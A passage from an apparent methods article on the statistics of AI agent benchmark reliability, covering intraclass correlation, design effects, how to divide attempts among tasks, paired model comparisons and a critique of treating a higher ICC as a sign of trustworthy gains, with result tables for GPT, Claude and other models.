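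Their combined ICC covers the three tasks on which the specialist model beats the language model alone. Before pooling, they subtracted each task's mean score so that differences between tasks would not count as differences between configurations and inflate the ICC.

Among genuine attempts, the combined ICC is 0.461, so λ is 0.461 / 0.539 = 0.86. Averaging five attempts raises the ratio to 4.3 and the reliability to 0.81. A reliability of 0.8 requires 4 / 0.86 = 4.7 attempts, which is the basis for the paper's advice to run each configuration about five times. Under the normal model, comparing one attempt from each of two random configurations ranks them correctly 74% of the time, and comparing averages of five does so 86% of the time.

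The advice is too optimistic for some tasks, because an evaluator who launches five attempts usually gets fewer than five genuine ones, and two of the three pooled tasks have an ICC well below the combined value. The last two columns of the table below combine the paper's completion rates with its hurdle failure rates.

| Task | ICC, genuine attempts | λ | Genuine attempts needed for 0.8 | Share of launched attempts that are genuine | Attempts to launch |
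|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 0.497 | 0.99 | 4.1 | 89% | 5 |
| RNA folding | 0.352 | 0.54 | 7.4 | 56% | 13 |
| Redshift | 0.362 | 0.57 | 7.1 | 35% | 20 |
| Astronomy questions | 0.069 | 0.07 | 54 | 91% | 59 |

Five launched attempts are enough only on the promoter task. These figures are averages over very different configurations. On the redshift task, for example, around 90% of completed attempts failed the hurdle when the agent received no extra information, and none failed when it received a full recipe. On the astronomy task, the configurations scored almost alike, so running 59 attempts per configuration to tell them apart would waste money.

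Excluding failed attempts also changes what the ICC measures, because it leaves out useless answers that users would still receive, even if those answers weren't genuine attempts. With all scored attempts included, the combined ICC is 0.394 and the number of attempts needed rises to 6.2.

A configuration's score can also be imprecise even when reliability is high. With five attempts, the average 95% interval on the promoter and RNA tasks extends about 13% of the distance between the trivial score and the specialist's score in each direction, compared with 92% on the redshift task. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that higher-scoring configurations vary less between attempts, so using the same number of attempts for every configuration gives the good ones too many and the poor ones too few.

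### How uncertain an accuracy estimate is

An evaluator who wants to estimate accuracy doesn't need to know which tasks are hard. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the average of k attempts at one task varies around the true accuracy with variance σ_B² + σ_W²/k. Averaging over n independent tasks divides this by n:

Var(estimated accuracy) = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nk)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more attempts per task reduce only the second. To bring in the ICC, let σ² be the total variance, so that σ_B² = ρσ² and σ_W² = (1 − ρ)σ². The formula becomes

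Var(estimated accuracy) = (σ²/nk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that nk attempts would give if each were at a different task. The second is the *design effect*, a term the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys. A pollster learns less from interviewing five people in one household than five people in different households, because members of a household tend to resemble each other, just as attempts at one task do.

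Leaving out the design effect can make an estimate look far too precise. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of accuracy, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nk)), that is correct for sampled tasks only if the ICC is 0. For GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 77.3% on 50 FRAMES questions with 64 attempts each, the formula gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Their results table reports plus or minus 8.5 points, which matches the spread of the 50 question averages. The difference comes from the design effect, which is about 32 at an ICC of 0.496. Its square root is 5.7, so the interval should be nearly six times as wide as the formula gives. The interval in the table is correct, but other evaluators should not copy the formula.

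### At most 1/ρ independent attempts

Dividing k by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that k attempts at one task are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Bay and Yearick call this the effective number of samples and credit the underlying result to Kish and William Cochran. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, which equals 1 + 1/λ.

| ICC | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
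|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

With an ICC of 0.75, all further attempts at a task together add at most a third of the information the first one gave. If an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails a task, one attempt shows which, and the remaining uncertainty is about the tasks the evaluator didn't include. Repeats are more useful at low ICCs. Bay and Yearick show that reaching half the maximum information available from repeating a task takes (1 − ρ)/ρ attempts, or nine at an ICC of 0.10. After those nine, the next attempt adds about a quarter as much as an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth as much.

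Their formula still holds when some pairs of attempts are more correlated than others, for example when attempts made close together are more alike than attempts made on different days. In that case, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

Zhou and colleagues measured the limit directly for their programming problems. Across models, excluding two that they had not run under comparable settings, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. A confidence interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. These models each wrote a single answer at a low temperature, so agents can gain more from repeats. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 3, which has an ICC of 0.296, the limit is 3.4, and unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 46%.

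### Dividing 400 attempts

If the total number of attempts, nk, is fixed, the noise term σ_W²/(nk) is fixed too, and only σ_B²/n depends on how the evaluator divides the attempts among tasks. Using as many tasks as possible therefore gives the most precise estimate. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the noise variance. In units of the noise variance, ten tasks with 40 attempts each give a variance of 5/10 + 1/400 = 0.5025, and one hundred tasks with four attempts each give 5/100 + 1/400 = 0.0525. The square root of 0.0525/0.5025 is 0.32, so the standard error is 68% lower, as they state.

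The measured ratios are all below 5, but the advice still holds. With a ratio of 1, the two variances are 0.1025 and 0.0125, so the standard error falls by 65%. At the lowest measured ratio, 0.44, it falls by 61%. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for an agent with 50% accuracy.

| Design | λ = 0.44 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 40 attempts each | 9.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
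| 100 tasks, 4 attempts each | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 400 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Using 400 different tasks is better still, and the ratio then makes no difference because every attempt is independent. Repeating a random subset of the tasks makes it possible to estimate the noise, which single attempts don't allow.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar comparison on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the measured variances. Much of this is expected, because asking each question three times leaves room for only a third as many questions, which raises the error by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. The better plan used new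 questions until all 200 had run out, then varied the wording of the prompt. Asking every question once also worked well until the questions ran out, but then its error stopped falling.

### When new tasks are expensive

The 400-attempt calculation treats new tasks as free. An engineering task that an expert has to write and test may cost as much as dozens of attempts. Suppose that adding a task costs c times as much as one attempt. A task with k attempts then costs c + k, and a fixed budget pays for a number of tasks proportional to 1/(c + k). The variance of the accuracy estimate is therefore proportional to

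(σ_B² + σ_W²/k)(c + k)

Zhou and colleagues give the value of k that makes this smallest, which in terms of the reliability ratio is

k = √(c/λ)

If a new task costs as much as 50 attempts, the best number of attempts per task is 10 for a λ of 0.5, 5 for a λ of 2, and 2 for a λ of 12.5. For the paper's own benchmark, where λ is about 3.6, five attempts per task would be best if a new task cost as much as 88 attempts.

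They conclude that repeated attempts become worthwhile when a problem requires more than about 3.5 times the resources of one attempt, because the formula then gives a k above 1. But k must be a whole number, and comparing k = 1 with k = 2 in the expression above shows that a second attempt is worthwhile only when c is more than 2λ, or about 7 on their benchmark.

The exact number of attempts matters little. By their calculation, running five attempts would widen the interval by 1.3% if problems cost ten times as much as the evaluator had assumed, and by 9% if they cost a tenth as much. A rough λ from a pilot with two or three attempts per task is therefore good enough for planning.

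### Fixed tasks and sampled tasks

All of these accuracy calculations treat the tasks as a sample. That is right for a claim about an agent's ability to repair software or answer research questions in general, because another benchmark of the same kind would contain other tasks. It is wrong for a claim about one particular list. A company may have 60 tasks that its agent must handle every week, or a developer may want to know whether an update changed the score on one named benchmark. No other tasks could have been on the list, so the differences between them add no uncertainty, and the variance is only

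σ_W²/(nk)

Repeated attempts now count in full, without the 1/ρ limit. NIST, the US standards institute, estimates the two quantities separately in AI 800-3. According to the news site Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is accuracy across a broader population of similar questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on a fixed set of tasks, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Their calculation uses only the 1.5-point standard deviation between full runs on the same 500 tasks, so 36 runs can show that one agent is a point better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would be better on 500 other bugs.

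Treating all attempts as one large sample is wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues calculated an interval as if 495 attempts (five at each of 99 problems) were independent, then compared it with the correct interval for each purpose. For the median model, it was about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because attempts at the same problem tend to have similar outcomes. It was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set, because it included differences in difficulty between problems, which are not due to chance when the problems are fixed.

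An evaluator may also care about one fixed benchmark but attempt only part of it. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and allows the evaluator to skip some tasks and repeat the others more often. The interval must then include the uncertainty about the skipped tasks. If the evaluator draws n of the N tasks at random, the standard correction from survey sampling gives

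(1 − n/N) × σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nk)

The first term is zero when the evaluator attempts every task, and close to its full size when n is a small part of N. Mustahsan and colleagues used 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions, so their questions are a sample even if the claim is only about FRAMES. If all attempts cost the same, skipping some tasks to repeat others makes the estimate less precise, because the first term is no longer zero and the second is unchanged.

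In *PhysDesignBench*, Sonnet 5.5 made three attempts at each of 26 engineering design tasks, and its mean score was 0.316. Resampling only the attempts within each task gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326. Resampling the tasks as well gave an interval of 0.230 to 0.400, which is eight times as wide.

The benchmark's published scores let us check both intervals against the formulas. The average within-task variance is 0.0036, so the standard error for fixed tasks is √(0.0036/78) = 0.0068, and the interval should run from 0.303 to 0.329. The published interval is slightly too narrow because resampling attempts within each task understates the noise. For sampled tasks, the standard deviation of the task averages is 0.225, so the standard error is 0.225/√26 = 0.044 and the interval is 0.23 to 0.40, which matches the published one.

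The narrow interval is appropriate for claims about how Sonnet 5.5 does on these 26 tasks, and the wide one for claims about physics-based engineering design. Even the wide interval may understate the uncertainty, because experts chose the tasks rather than drawing them at random from all possible design problems.

With an ICC of 0.93, more attempts would hardly narrow the wide interval, because even removing all the attempt-to-attempt noise would narrow it by only about 1%. Halving its width would take around 104 tasks instead of 26.

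## Comparing models with the two measures

Mustahsan and colleagues proposed using the ICC to measure an agent's consistency and to check whether a gain in accuracy is real, but their own data show problems with both uses. The ICC rises when an agent's success rates spread out across tasks, even if its attempts at each task are no more alike than before.

### Sixty-four attempts per question

The experiments ran in October 2025 on two sets of questions. GAIA tests general assistants with 165 questions at three levels. The 53 in Level 1 need at most five steps and one tool, the 86 in Level 2 need five to ten steps and several tools, and the 26 in Level 3 may need any number of steps. The researchers also drew 50 questions at random from the 824 in FRAMES, whose answers combine facts from several documents. Each agent attempted each question 64 times. Another language model, o4-mini, compared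 every answer with the correct one and marked it as a pass or a fail. Attempts that crashed or took longer than 120 seconds counted as fails.

GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, attempted all of GAIA. The paper reports accuracy, between-task variance and ICC, and the other columns below are calculated from these. The within-task variance is σ_B²(1 − ρ)/ρ, and the disagreement rate is twice that. With 64 attempts, the plug-in bias is small enough to ignore.

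| GAIA | Accuracy | ICC | Ratio | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 1.3 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.4 | 0.185 | 0.054 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.9 | 0.187 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.4 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 9% |
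| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 1.7 | 0.160 | 0.094 | 19% |

More models attempted the 50 FRAMES questions.

| FRAMES, 50 questions | Accuracy | ICC | Ratio | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 | 1.0 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.4% | 0.655 | 1.9 | 0.144 | 0.076 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 0.689 | 2.2 | 0.156 | 0.070 | 14% |
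| GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 | 2.8 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 0.713 | 2.5 | 0.174 | 0.070 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.8% | 0.663 | 2.0 | 0.157 | 0.080 | 16% |
| GPT-4o without search | 38.2% | 0.712 | 2.5 | 0.171 | 0.069 | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.2% | 0.617 | 1.6 | 0.169 | 0.105 | 21% |

The abstract gives the FRAMES range as 0.4955 to 0.7118, but the highest value in the results table is 0.735, for GPT-4o with search. The 0.7118 is for GPT-4o without search.

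Seven of these setups also attempted a random sample of 50 GAIA questions.

| GAIA, 50 questions | Accuracy | ICC | Ratio | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 59.4% | 0.745 | 2.9 | 0.183 | 0.063 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 0.756 | 3.1 | 0.184 | 0.059 | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.3% | 0.738 | 2.8 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 12% |
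| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 0.772 | 3.4 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.3% | 0.699 | 2.3 | 0.123 | 0.053 | 11% |
| GPT-4o with search | 21.6% | 0.671 | 2.0 | 0.115 | 0.056 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.0% | 0.736 | 2.8 | 0.085 | 0.031 | 6% |

The Claude models could search the web, while Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek could not, so the tables compare complete setups more than models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the others from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

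The researchers also tested a slower "deep research" agent built on o4-mini, with only eight attempts per question. It scored 74.6% on 100 FRAMES questions with an ICC of 0.664, and 40.0% on all of GAIA with an ICC of 0.621. With so few attempts, the plug-in bias is no longer negligible, and removing it lowers the ICCs to about 0.65 and 0.60. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from a single agent of this kind.

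### Twice the ICC and twice the noise

On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 has a higher ICC than GPT-4o (0.629 against 0.304) but is less consistent between attempts. Its within-task variance is 0.094, compared with 0.044 for GPT-4o, so two attempts at the same question end differently 19% of the time for GPT-5 and 9% of the time for GPT-4o. These figures contradict Mustahsan and colleagues, who take the higher ICC as a gain in consistency and suggest that GPT-5's better reasoning makes it succeed or fail on hard questions "more deterministically".

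The ICC rose because the between-task variance grew by a larger factor than the noise did. GPT-4o nearly always fails almost every Level 3 question, so its success rates cluster near zero. GPT-5 usually gets some of these questions right and rarely gets others right. Its between-task variance is 8.4 times GPT-4o's and its noise is 2.2 times GPT-4o's, so its reliability ratio is 3.9 times as large.

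After GPT-5 passes a question once, it passes again 79% of the time, and after a failure it passes 16% of the time. For GPT-4o the figures are 34% and 5%. The gap between a model's two figures is its ICC, so the result of one attempt is more informative about the next for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is the more repeatable agent on Level 3, mostly because it fails 93% of its attempts and those failures nearly always repeat.

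On the 50-question GAIA sample, Qwen3 and GPT-5 have almost the same ICC (0.736 and 0.745), even though GPT-5's noise is twice as large. The ICCs are similar because GPT-5's between-task variance is also about twice as large. Judged by ICC alone, the two agents would seem equally consistent.

On the same sample, GPT-5 has an ICC 0.011 lower than that of the less accurate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ICC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is no evidence of the "critical tension" between capability and consistency that Mustahsan and colleagues infer from it.

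On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search is less consistent than GPT-4o with search by all three measures. It has a lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735), a lower reliability ratio and a higher within-task variance. Its accuracy, however, is 13.8 percentage points higher.

### Does a gain need a higher ICC to be trustworthy?

According to the paper's abstract, when one component of a larger system replaces another, "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". The conference poster by Mustahsan and colleagues repeats the sentence without mentioning replacement. By this rule, GPT-5's 13.8-point gain on FRAMES is not trustworthy.

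The best case for the rule comes from system design. Suppose a search agent passes its findings to a second agent that writes a report. If the search agent always fails on the same kinds of question, the designer can identify those questions by testing and send them elsewhere. If it fails at random, the designer has to check every result. A more accurate search agent could therefore be harder to build a system around if its failures are random. The paper also recommends the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy, which is sound if both attempted the same pass-or-fail tasks. Equal accuracy means equal total variance, so the agent with the higher ICC must have the lower disagreement rate.

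They also suggest using better prompts or tools to make an agent more consistent without changing its accuracy. This is possible, but under pass-or-fail scoring it requires pushing success rates on individual tasks toward 0 or 1, so the total improvement on some tasks equals the total decline on others. For example, turning the coin-flip agent into the steady one would make it always pass five tasks and always fail the other five.

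None of this bears on whether a gain is real. That depends on how far the measured difference could have arisen by chance. Let σ_d² be the variance, over tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success rates. With k attempts per agent at each of n sampled tasks, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is the square root of

[σ_d² + (σ_W1² + σ_W2²)/k] / n

where σ_W1² and σ_W2² are the agents' within-task variances. For a claim about one fixed list of tasks, σ_d² drops out and only noise remains. The first term depends on how similarly the agents respond to the tasks:

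σ_d² = σ_B1² + σ_B2² − 2r·σ_B1·σ_B2

where r is the correlation between their success rates. If the same tasks are hard for both, r is high and much of the variation in difficulty cancels. This is why a paired comparison, which takes the difference on each task before averaging, is usually more precise than a comparison of two separate accuracies.

The ICC's formula doesn't include n or k. The ICC describes a single attempt, so it stays the same whether the evaluator runs two attempts or 64, although luck is far less likely to explain a gain with 64. A larger spread between tasks raises the ICC but also makes the difference in accuracy less certain, unless the agents' success rates are closely correlated, and this counts against the rule. On Level 3, GPT-5's 95% interval for accuracy runs from 28.1% to 60.4%, nearly three times as wide as GPT-4o's interval of 1.0% to 12.2%.

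Two comparisons on FRAMES test the rule. The paper does not publish r, so the calculation uses 0.42, a correlation that *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found between the task scores of two leading coding agents.

| FRAMES | From GPT-4o to GPT-5, both with search | From Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-4o with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 13.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Change in ICC | −0.24 | +0.02 |
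| Standard error, similar questions in general | 5.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Standard error, these 50 questions only | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

GPT-5's gain is about 20 standard errors on these 50 questions and almost 2.5 for similar questions in general. It would stay significant at the 5% level for any r above about 0.1, so a gain can be trustworthy even when the ICC falls. GPT-4o's 1.2-point lead over Gemini comes with a higher ICC, but chance could easily explain it, even on the fixed 50 questions. Strictly, the rule makes a higher ICC only a necessary condition. But the paper also treats it as a good sign, concluding from the joint rise in score and ICC on GAIA that GPT-5's gains reflect real capability and "not fortunate sampling". Those gains are real, but the ICC adds no evidence for them, since the Level 3 gain of 37.6 points is already about 4.5 standard errors even without pairing.

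The rule also does badly when a system needs the same component to succeed repeatedly, which is the case that should favor it. GPT-5 answers a random FRAMES question correctly twice in a row 68% of the time, and GPT-4o 57% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, GPT-4o would do better only if the system needed about 19 correct answers in a row to the same question, so GPT-5 is the better component for most designs even though it is less consistent.

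Mustahsan and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. In their methods section, they recommend paired tests for comparing agents. They warn that a low ICC does not make a benchmark bad, since some tasks require exploration, and that an ICC below 0.50 can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty. They also caution against using the ICC to justify deploying inconsistent agents where mistakes have serious consequences. However, they did not check how consistent the judge was, so some of the noise they attribute to the agents may come from the judge.

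The paper's most useful advice is to report the within-task variance alongside accuracy and the ICC. This would have shown readers at once that GPT-5's noise on Level 3 was higher. But the paper omits the variance from its results tables and from its proposed reporting format, which has accuracy, the ICC and the between-question standard error.

### Paired comparisons of newer agents

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models in October 2026 on 100 software changes that engineers wrote for the evaluation, with five attempts each and partial credit. They base their ranking claims on paired differences. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and the paired 95% interval for the 3.6-point difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7. With the published task intervals and r = 0.42, the formula above gives nearly the same width, plus or minus 5.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would give plus or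 minus 7.2 points.

Claude Fable 5.1 is a newer counterexample to the ICC rule. It scored 6.5 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a paired interval of 1.6 to 10.5. But its scores vary more between attempts at the same task (an average standard deviation of 16.9 points against 11.0) and its task averages are closer together, so its ICC is almost certainly lower.

The paper reports no ICCs, but the published figures put upper limits on them. The average noise variance is at least the square of the average standard deviation, so the ICC is at most about 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Fable 5.1.

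Fable's total score was the steadiest of the seven, with a run-to-run interval of only plus or minus 0.4 points, although Fable had the most noise within tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that the variation averages out over 100 tasks. This accounts for part of the steadiness, but noise of that size should still produce an interval of at least 1.5 points. The rest is probably luck, because a standard deviation calculated from five totals is very imprecise.

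*SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark of engineering simulation models, shows that a ranking can reverse from one run to the next. In the first of three runs over 101 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 4.9 points, but in the second it lost by 1.8. The paired difference over all three runs was 1.1 points, with an interval from −5.8 to 7.7.

Paired tests can compare consistency as well as accuracy. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. One test counts the tasks that enter or leave the set an agent passes every time. Another compares the number of passes on each task. When the researchers rewrote ambiguous instructions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and 48 more tasks entered the always-passed set than left it. For Kimi 2.5, the number of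 passes per task rose significantly, but the net gain of nine always-passed tasks was small enough to be chance, so the tests established a gain in accuracy but not in full reliability.

### Floors and ceilings

If an agent passes almost nothing or almost everything, its results can't vary much between attempts. On GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o's accuracy is 6.6%, so its disagreement rate can't exceed 12%. GPT-5's accuracy is 44.2%, which allows a rate of up to 49%. Its actual rate is 19%, which is above GPT-4o's limit.

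Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report evidence of this across ten open-weight models. Each model attempted 396 tasks three times with each of two scaffolds. The tasks range from those that take a person under five minutes to those that take more than two hours. Their "variance amplification factor" is the variance of success rates on the longer half of the tasks divided by the variance on the shorter half. They sometimes describe it as run-to-run variability, but they calculate the variance over tasks, so it is closer to a between-task measure.

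The factor was high for the strongest models and low for the weakest, whose variance shrank on long tasks because, in the paper's words, they "fail uniformly". Accuracy alone predicts most of this pattern. The table compares the reported factor with the same ratio calculated from μ(1 − μ), the total variance that accuracy implies.

| Model | Accuracy, shorter tasks | Accuracy, longer tasks | Ratio implied by accuracy | Reported factor |
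|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
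| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores at the bottom of the accuracy scale on long tasks. The four strongest models score near the top on short tasks, which makes the denominator small and the factor large. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability and advise choosing models that combine it with high accuracy on long tasks. The factor adds little to the two accuracies because it follows so closely from them.

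The same limits help explain a result that surprised Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 15 models on GAIA and thought consistency might be lowest on the middle level, where outcomes seem most uncertain, but it usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty. The October 2025 data show both patterns. From Level 1 to Level 3, GPT-4o's disagreement rate falls from 16% to 12% to 9% as its accuracy approaches the floor, while GPT-5's rises from 11% to 13% to 19% as its accuracy moves away from the ceiling.

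In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also object to the ICC mainly because of ceilings. They argue that it breaks down for well-behaved agents, whose scores are nearly all high. Scores then differ so little between tasks that even slight noise makes up a large share of the remaining variance. Their own study measures how consistently automated judges score the same recorded work, and it uses the average within-case standard deviation instead.

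That avoids the ceiling problem but can be more reassuring than it should be. One framework's judges had an average standard deviation of 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they gave the same pass-or-fail verdict in all five repetitions for an average of only 82% of cases. Small fluctuations change the verdict when a score is close to the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of unchanged verdicts.

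Within-task variance and the disagreement rate also have floor and ceiling effects, as GPT-4o's 9% shows. Neither measure separates consistency from ability, so both should be reported with accuracy.

### Labels made for clinical raters

Mustahsan and colleagues label ICC values "poor", "moderate" or "good", with boundaries at 0.50 and 0.75. These labels come from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, which also has an "excellent" band above 0.90. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) applies all four bands to panels of AI judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* instead labels values below 0.60 "poor to moderate" and values from 0.60 to 0.75 "moderate to good". It places the judge GPT-4o-mini, with an ICC of 0.58, in the lower band, although that value is "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale.

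The more serious problem is that the labels grade how well a measurement tells subjects apart. When two clinicians measure the flexibility of patients' spines, disagreement between them is error, and a high ICC means that the measurement distinguishes patients reliably. In an agent benchmark, tasks take the place of patients, but few people run a benchmark to find out which tasks are hard. The variation between attempts is mostly the agent's own behavior, which users will also experience, so it is part of what the evaluator wants to know.

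As a result, an agent with a worse label can be more consistent between attempts, which is the opposite of what a user would expect. GPT-4o is rated "poor" on GAIA Level 3 and GPT-5 "good" on Level 1, but GPT-4o's attempts disagree 9% of the time and GPT-5's 11%. An agent that passed every task on every attempt would get no label.

Fifty questions are also too few to place models reliably on either side of a cutoff. On the GAIA sample, GPT-5's ICC of 0.745 is labeled "moderate" and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.756 is labeled "good", but the standard errors are about 0.04, so either model could belong in either band.

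### ICCs from different task sets

The ICC and the disagreement rate both depend on the benchmark's tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent passes each of 50 tasks half the time, so its ICC is 0. If the benchmark then adds 25 tasks that the agent always passes and 25 that it always fails, the between-task and within-task variances are both 0.125 and the ICC rises to 0.50. The disagreement rate falls from 50% to 25%, although the agent performs the same as before on the original 50 tasks.

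GPT-5's ICC is 0.774, 0.745 and 0.629 on the three levels of GAIA and 0.496 on FRAMES. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that FRAMES gives cleaner evaluations than the hardest GAIA questions. This is true of GPT-4o, but the order reverses for GPT-5, so the difference depends on the model as well as the questions.

ICCs published in 2026 vary even more. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, reports 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion, depending on the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on professional tasks. The tasks, the graders and the method of calculating the ICC all differ, so these figures don't show that Sonnet is more than twice as consistent as the voice agents.

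The ICC also depends on the kind of score. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures how often agents cause damage, compares its ICC for a yes-or-no outcome with an earlier benchmark's 0.48 for continuous scores, but notes that the two are different quantities. The coding results of Vrdoljak and colleagues allow a rough check. If only full credit counts as a pass, fitting the beta-binomial model to the published counts gives ICCs of about 0.7 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.3 for Claude Fable 5.1. These values are lower than the upper limits for partial-credit scores, but the models rank in the same order.

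Simpler measures of consistency also depend on the benchmark. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* counts a task as unstable if its five scores do not all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Of the paper's professional tasks, 38% were unstable for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22% for the older Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 was more stable than Opus 5.

An agent's measured instability can change over time, even on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25% of 87 tasks in one series of runs. In a separate series on 50 of those tasks, with the same configuration, it was unstable on 23 (46%), compared with about 13 expected. A difference of that size between two models could easily be mistaken for a difference in consistency.

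### Reading a comparison step by step

The comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on FRAMES, both with search, can serve as a worked example.

1. **Check that the agents faced the same test.** They should have attempted the same tasks, equally often, with the same tools and grader, and preferably over the same period. Both agents made 64 attempts at the same 50 questions. Unequal numbers of attempts would bias plug-in ICCs by different amounts.

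2. **Compare accuracy using the paired difference.** GPT-5 leads by 13.8 points, with a standard error of 0.7 points for these questions and roughly 5.6 for similar ones. The ICC plays no part in this step. (Whether a benchmark ranks models reliably is a separate question, since reliability depends on what the benchmark is meant to tell apart, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*.)

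3. **Look at both variances before the ICC.** From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the between-task variance falls from 0.174 to 0.088 and the within-task variance rises from 0.063 to 0.089. Under the normal model, the 95% intervals for the ICC are 0.66 to 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.40 to 0.60 for GPT-5, so the drop is larger than chance would explain.

4. **Use the ratio to plan attempts, or take its logarithm to see what changed.** Finding out which questions an agent can answer, with a reliability of 0.8, takes two attempts per question for GPT-4o and five for GPT-5. The logarithm of the ratio falls by 1.04, of which 0.68 comes from the smaller spread between questions and 0.36 from the extra noise. About two thirds of the drop in the ratio therefore has nothing to do with less repeatable attempts.

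5. **Judge consistency by the disagreement rate, next to accuracy.** Two attempts at the same question end differently 13% of the time for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. At their accuracies, the highest possible rates are 46% and 35%, so the floor and ceiling do not explain why GPT-5 varies more.

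## Telling tasks apart and telling models apart

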